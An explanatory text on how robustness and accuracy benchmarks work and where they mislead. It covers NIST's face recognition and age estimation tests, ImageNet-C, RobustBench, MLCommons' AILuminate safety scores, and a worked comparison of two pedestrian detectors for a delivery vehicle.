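Among standards bodies, NIST has kept the best record of progress. Since 2002, it has published tests of programs that search for faces. Developers anywhere can submit a finished program for free, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that developers have no access to the test photographs. NIST doesn't adjust the programs, and each developer can submit a new one only once every four months, which leaves little opportunity to tune a program to the test.

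In the "one-to-many" test, a program receives a photograph and searches a database for the same person. NIST measures two kinds of error:

miss rate = searches that fail to return the right person ÷ searches for people in the database

false alarm rate = searches that return anybody ÷ searches for people who are not in the database.

The program gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user sets the threshold that the score must reach. A high threshold prevents false alarms but also hides some correct matches. Police investigators may set no threshold and look through the 50 most similar faces. Their false alarm rate is 100 percent, because the program returns 50 faces even if the right person isn't in the database. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of photographs a day can't review 50 faces for each one, so it needs a high threshold.

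Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, repeated a 2013 test exactly, using a database of 1.6 million people:

| Error | Best program, October 2013 | Best program, June 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| Right person not in the first 20 places | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Right person missed, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

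This repeat meets all three of ISO/IEC's conditions. It included about 50,000 searches for people in the database, so the 95 percent interval for the 0.23 percent is narrow, at about 0.19 to 0.27 percent. But the amount of progress depends on the measure. Investigators who review every candidate gained three times as much as an office that needs a high threshold.

The table also compares the best program of each year, and these came from different companies. A customer who still used the 2013 program in 2018 had gained nothing, so Grother and colleagues advise users to find out how old their installed version is. Progress was also uneven. Between 2010 and 2013, NEC reduced its misses by only about 30 percent, and other active developers by about 10 percent. The big improvement came when developers switched to deep neural networks.

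NIST had also assembled a larger collection of police photographs by 2018. At most settings, programs missed about twice as many people in this collection as in the old one. If NIST had compared the 2013 results on the old photographs with the 2018 results on the new ones, it would have seen only about half the improvement.

By early 2021, the best programs put the right person first in nearly 99.9 percent of searches of a database of 12 million people. The best miss rate at one false alarm per 1,000 searches had fallen from 10.7 percent in 2018 to between 3 and 5 percent. This comparison is less reliable than the repeat of the 2013 test because NIST removed some unsuitable pictures in March 2020, such as tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts. Removing them lowered every program's miss rate, so part of the improvement may come from the change in pictures.

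These low error rates apply to good portraits, mostly taken with an attendant present. Grother and colleagues also tested photographs from self-service kiosks for registered travellers. Faces in these photographs are sometimes cut off at the edge or tilted downwards, and error rates were often above 20 percent, even for the more accurate programs.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which recognition should work. In one version, the head may turn or nod by up to 5 degrees and tilt sideways by up to 8. This is an input range like the delivery vehicle's, but it covers head angles instead of rain.

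Recent face recognition programs can succeed well outside that range. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs. Programs from about 2023 found him from a picture with his head turned by 60 degrees, and programs from 2026 did so at 90 degrees. Results for one man's face only illustrate the progress, but they are consistent with the larger tests. Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, children's faces and injuries.

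NIST used the same approach for programs that estimate a person's age. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes an exact repeat of a 2014 study with 6.2 million visa photographs. Most, but not all, of the new programs were better than the best one from 2014, so a newer program isn't necessarily better.

### ImageNet-C

Wang and colleagues observe that researchers usually assess robustness to unintended changes with benchmarks, which need to be effective and widely recognised. The best-known benchmark for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, from 2018. It applies 15 artificial changes, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to 50,000 photographs at five levels of severity, producing 3.75 million test pictures.

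The main score is the mean corruption error. For each change c, the tester adds up the network's error rates E at the five severities and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, the old reference network, whose error rates are A:

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 changes:

mCE = (CE₁ + CE₂ + … + CE₁₅) ÷ 15.

Here is an invented example with only two changes:

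| Change | Network's error rates | Sum | Reference sum | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 250 | 400 | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 20, 22, 25, 28, 35% | 130 | 260 | 50.0% |

The mean is 56.25 percent. AlexNet itself always scores 100 percent, and lower is better.

Dividing by the reference stops the hardest changes from dominating the average, but it also makes equal improvements count differently. If the developer cuts 26 points from the brightness sum, the brightness corruption error falls by 10 points, while the same cut to the noise sum lowers the noise corruption error by only 6.5.

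Mean corruption error also mixes accuracy with robustness, because it doesn't subtract the errors on unaltered pictures as the relative version does. Suppose one network errs on 24 percent of unaltered pictures and 60 percent of altered ones, while a newer network errs on 14 percent of unaltered pictures and 52 percent of altered ones. The newer network would normally get the better score, even though its error rate rises by 38 points on altered pictures and the older network's rises by 36.

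In 2018 a common network called ResNet-50 scored about 77 percent. By the end of 2021, researchers at Facebook had lowered this to about 34 percent with a much larger network that had learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. The test has since become much less useful for the strongest networks, because developers now train on huge collections of web pictures that already include blurred and compressed images. A network may therefore score well only because it has seen such changes before. In response, researchers introduced a replacement called LAION-C in 2025, with six new changes. The best networks matched or outperformed the best human viewers on these, although many others struggled.

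### RobustBench

RobustBench, which began in 2020, ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attacks. Its best-known list uses 10,000 small pictures in ten categories. An attack may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench tests every classifier with the same four attack programs, together called AutoAttack, so developers can't improve their scores by choosing a weak attack.

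The score is the share of all pictures that a network classifies correctly both before the attacks and after every one of them. If it is right about 9,300 original pictures and the attacks succeed on 1,900 of those, its score is

(9,300 − 1,900) ÷ 10,000 = 74 percent.

A stronger attack could still lower this figure. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks that researchers design for a particular network.

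The best score was about 66 percent in late 2020, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent in 2024. They predicted that scores would level off at around 90 percent even with larger networks and more training. People also scored around 90 percent in the team's experiments, because some attacks changed a picture so much that it no longer showed the original object. A network could therefore score 100 percent only by wrongly naming the original object in those pictures.

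The fixed limit makes the results comparable but narrows what they show. The network that performs best at 8 steps may not be the best at 16, and neither result is evidence of how well a network handles rain.

### Language models

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a family of tests for language models. The first full safety test, from December 2024, used 24,000 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons published half the prompts for practice and kept the other half secret for official tests. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and the tester calculates the share that do.

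MLCommons gives each system one of five grades based on the share of its answers that break the rules. A system gets the highest grade if fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers break them. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from freely available models. For example, a system is "good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as the reference, and "fair" if it gives 1.5 to 3 times as many.

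In October 2025, MLCommons published an early version of a second test, which compares a model's answers to ordinary prompts with its answers to hostile versions of them. The difference is a performance drop, which MLCommons calls the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to ordinary prompts − share of safe answers to hostile prompts.

The average gap was about 20 percentage points for text models and about 25 for models that also accept pictures. If a model gives safe answers to 95 percent of ordinary prompts, a 20-point gap means its unsafe answers rise from 5 to 25 percent. Like the drop in rain, the gap is hard to interpret without the share of safe answers to ordinary prompts.

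In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It divides the work into choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. These steps resemble the workflow in the ISO/IEC report on robustness, but the guidance concerns language models in general.

A NIST report on statistics from February 2026, AI 800-3, separates two questions that a single score often confuses. One is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and the other is how well it would do on similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 400 of 500 questions right. Its score on the benchmark is exactly 80 percent, and repeating the test won't change it. But if the 500 questions are a random sample of a larger field, the standard error for that field is

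√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.8 points.

The model's true score could easily be 77 or 83 percent. A newer model that scores 82 percent on the same 500 questions is better on this benchmark, but the test gives only weak evidence that it is better in actual use.

### How scores can rise without real progress

A developer who knows which changes a test will use can train the network on them. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with one type of distortion. The networks outperformed people on that type but remained poor on others. Training on black and white speckles, for instance, didn't help with a different kind of random noise. If the delivery vehicle's developers train the detector with the same rain software that the testers use, its score could drop by one point in the test instead of five, but still drop as much as before in real rain. The test's makers can guard against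 this by keeping some pictures and at least one type of change secret, as NIST does with its photographs.

A test is saturated when most systems do so well that it can no longer separate them. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers are narrowing. One of NIST's larger tests included about 154,000 searches for people in the database. Two programs with miss rates of 0.10 and 0.12 percent would miss about 154 and 185 of them, a difference of about 31. If the two results were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 36. Faulty labels also matter more when miss rates are this low, because a few dozen mislabelled photographs can decide which program ranks higher.

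ImageNet-C has kept AlexNet as its reference, so old and new scores are comparable. When a test's reference changes, they no longer are. Under AILuminate's grading rule, for example, a system with 2 percent bad answers is "good" if the reference has 3 percent. If a better reference with 1 percent replaces it, the system's grade drops to "fair" even though its answers are the same.

The group of competitors can also change. According to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, new participants must now reach a minimum accuracy in a simpler test that compares two photographs. This saves NIST from running weak programs, but it will tend to raise the average of all entrants even if no program improves. Anyone tracking progress over the years should therefore follow a fixed group of developers or only the best results.

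An average score can hide how badly a program does in the worst condition. In NIST's 2018 results, when the two photographs were up to two years apart, a program from Megvii failed to put the right person first in 0.94 percent of searches and one from ISystems in 1.01 percent. When they were 18 years apart, Megvii's program failed in 11.1 percent and ISystems' in only 4.0 percent. A test with mostly recent photographs would rank Megvii's program higher, although it is a much worse choice for a database of old pictures.

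### Two detectors for the delivery vehicle

The same thing can happen to the makers of the delivery vehicle. Suppose they compare two detectors on equal numbers of pedestrians in four conditions. The figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Detector A finds | Detector B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 98% | 95% |
| Dim light | 97% | 94% |
| Low sun | 97% | 93% |
| Heavy rain | 84% | 92% |
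| Average | 94.0% | 93.5% |

Detector A has the better average and scores higher in three of the four conditions. If the operator keeps the vehicle off the road in heavy rain, A is the better choice, averaging 97.3 percent against 94.0.

But if the input range includes heavy rain, A misses 16 percent of the pedestrians there, twice as many as B. Its drop from clear daylight is 14 points, so it fails the makers' limit of 4, while B passes with a drop of 3. In a wet town where 40 percent of pedestrians appear in heavy rain and the rest are spread evenly over the other conditions, even the overall result favours B:

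Detector A: 0.6 × 97.3 + 0.4 × 84 ≈ 92.0 percent

Detector B: 0.6 × 94.0 + 0.4 × 92 = 93.2 percent.

The order changes when about 29 percent of pedestrians are in heavy rain. A public ranking can't reflect this because its organisers don't know where the vehicle will drive.

### Why a leaderboard rank is not an acceptance decision

Several companies can truthfully claim to lead the same test. In one round of NIST's one-to-many test, NEC led for kiosk photographs and for pictures taken many years apart, Cloudwalk for side views and border photographs, and SenseTime for webcam pictures, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. Rankings in NIST's age estimation test also depend on the people pictured, the image resolution and the age limit, as Singal reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the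 use case* (2026).

Ranks can also change within weeks. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its program had achieved "top performance" in the one-to-many test. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose sharply in the rankings a month later.

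A rank also has no pass mark. It depends on which other detectors were tested, so the best of ten poor detectors still comes first. NIST states that naming a product in its results does not imply a recommendation. In his 2026 talk, Grother lists absolute and relative performance among the things the benchmarks measure, but marks certification and procurement with an exclamation mark, which means "not" in programming.

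Even a very low error rate may be unacceptable in use. Suppose an operator uses a leading program to search for five wanted people among 10,000 travellers a day. If the operator sets the false alarm rate to 3 in 1,000, the level NIST uses for its ranking, the program will raise about 30 false alarms a day and at most five correct ones, so at least six out of seven alarms will point to the wrong person. What happens to those people depends on staff and procedures, which NIST's test doesn't cover.

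By March 2026, false face recognition matches had contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One woman, eight months pregnant, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. These cases don't show how often the programs err, but they do show that a safe system needs more than a good program.

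The delivery vehicle's makers can use a public ranking to decide which detectors to try first. They then have to test each candidate with their own camera, across their own range of rain and light, and against the limit they set beforehand.
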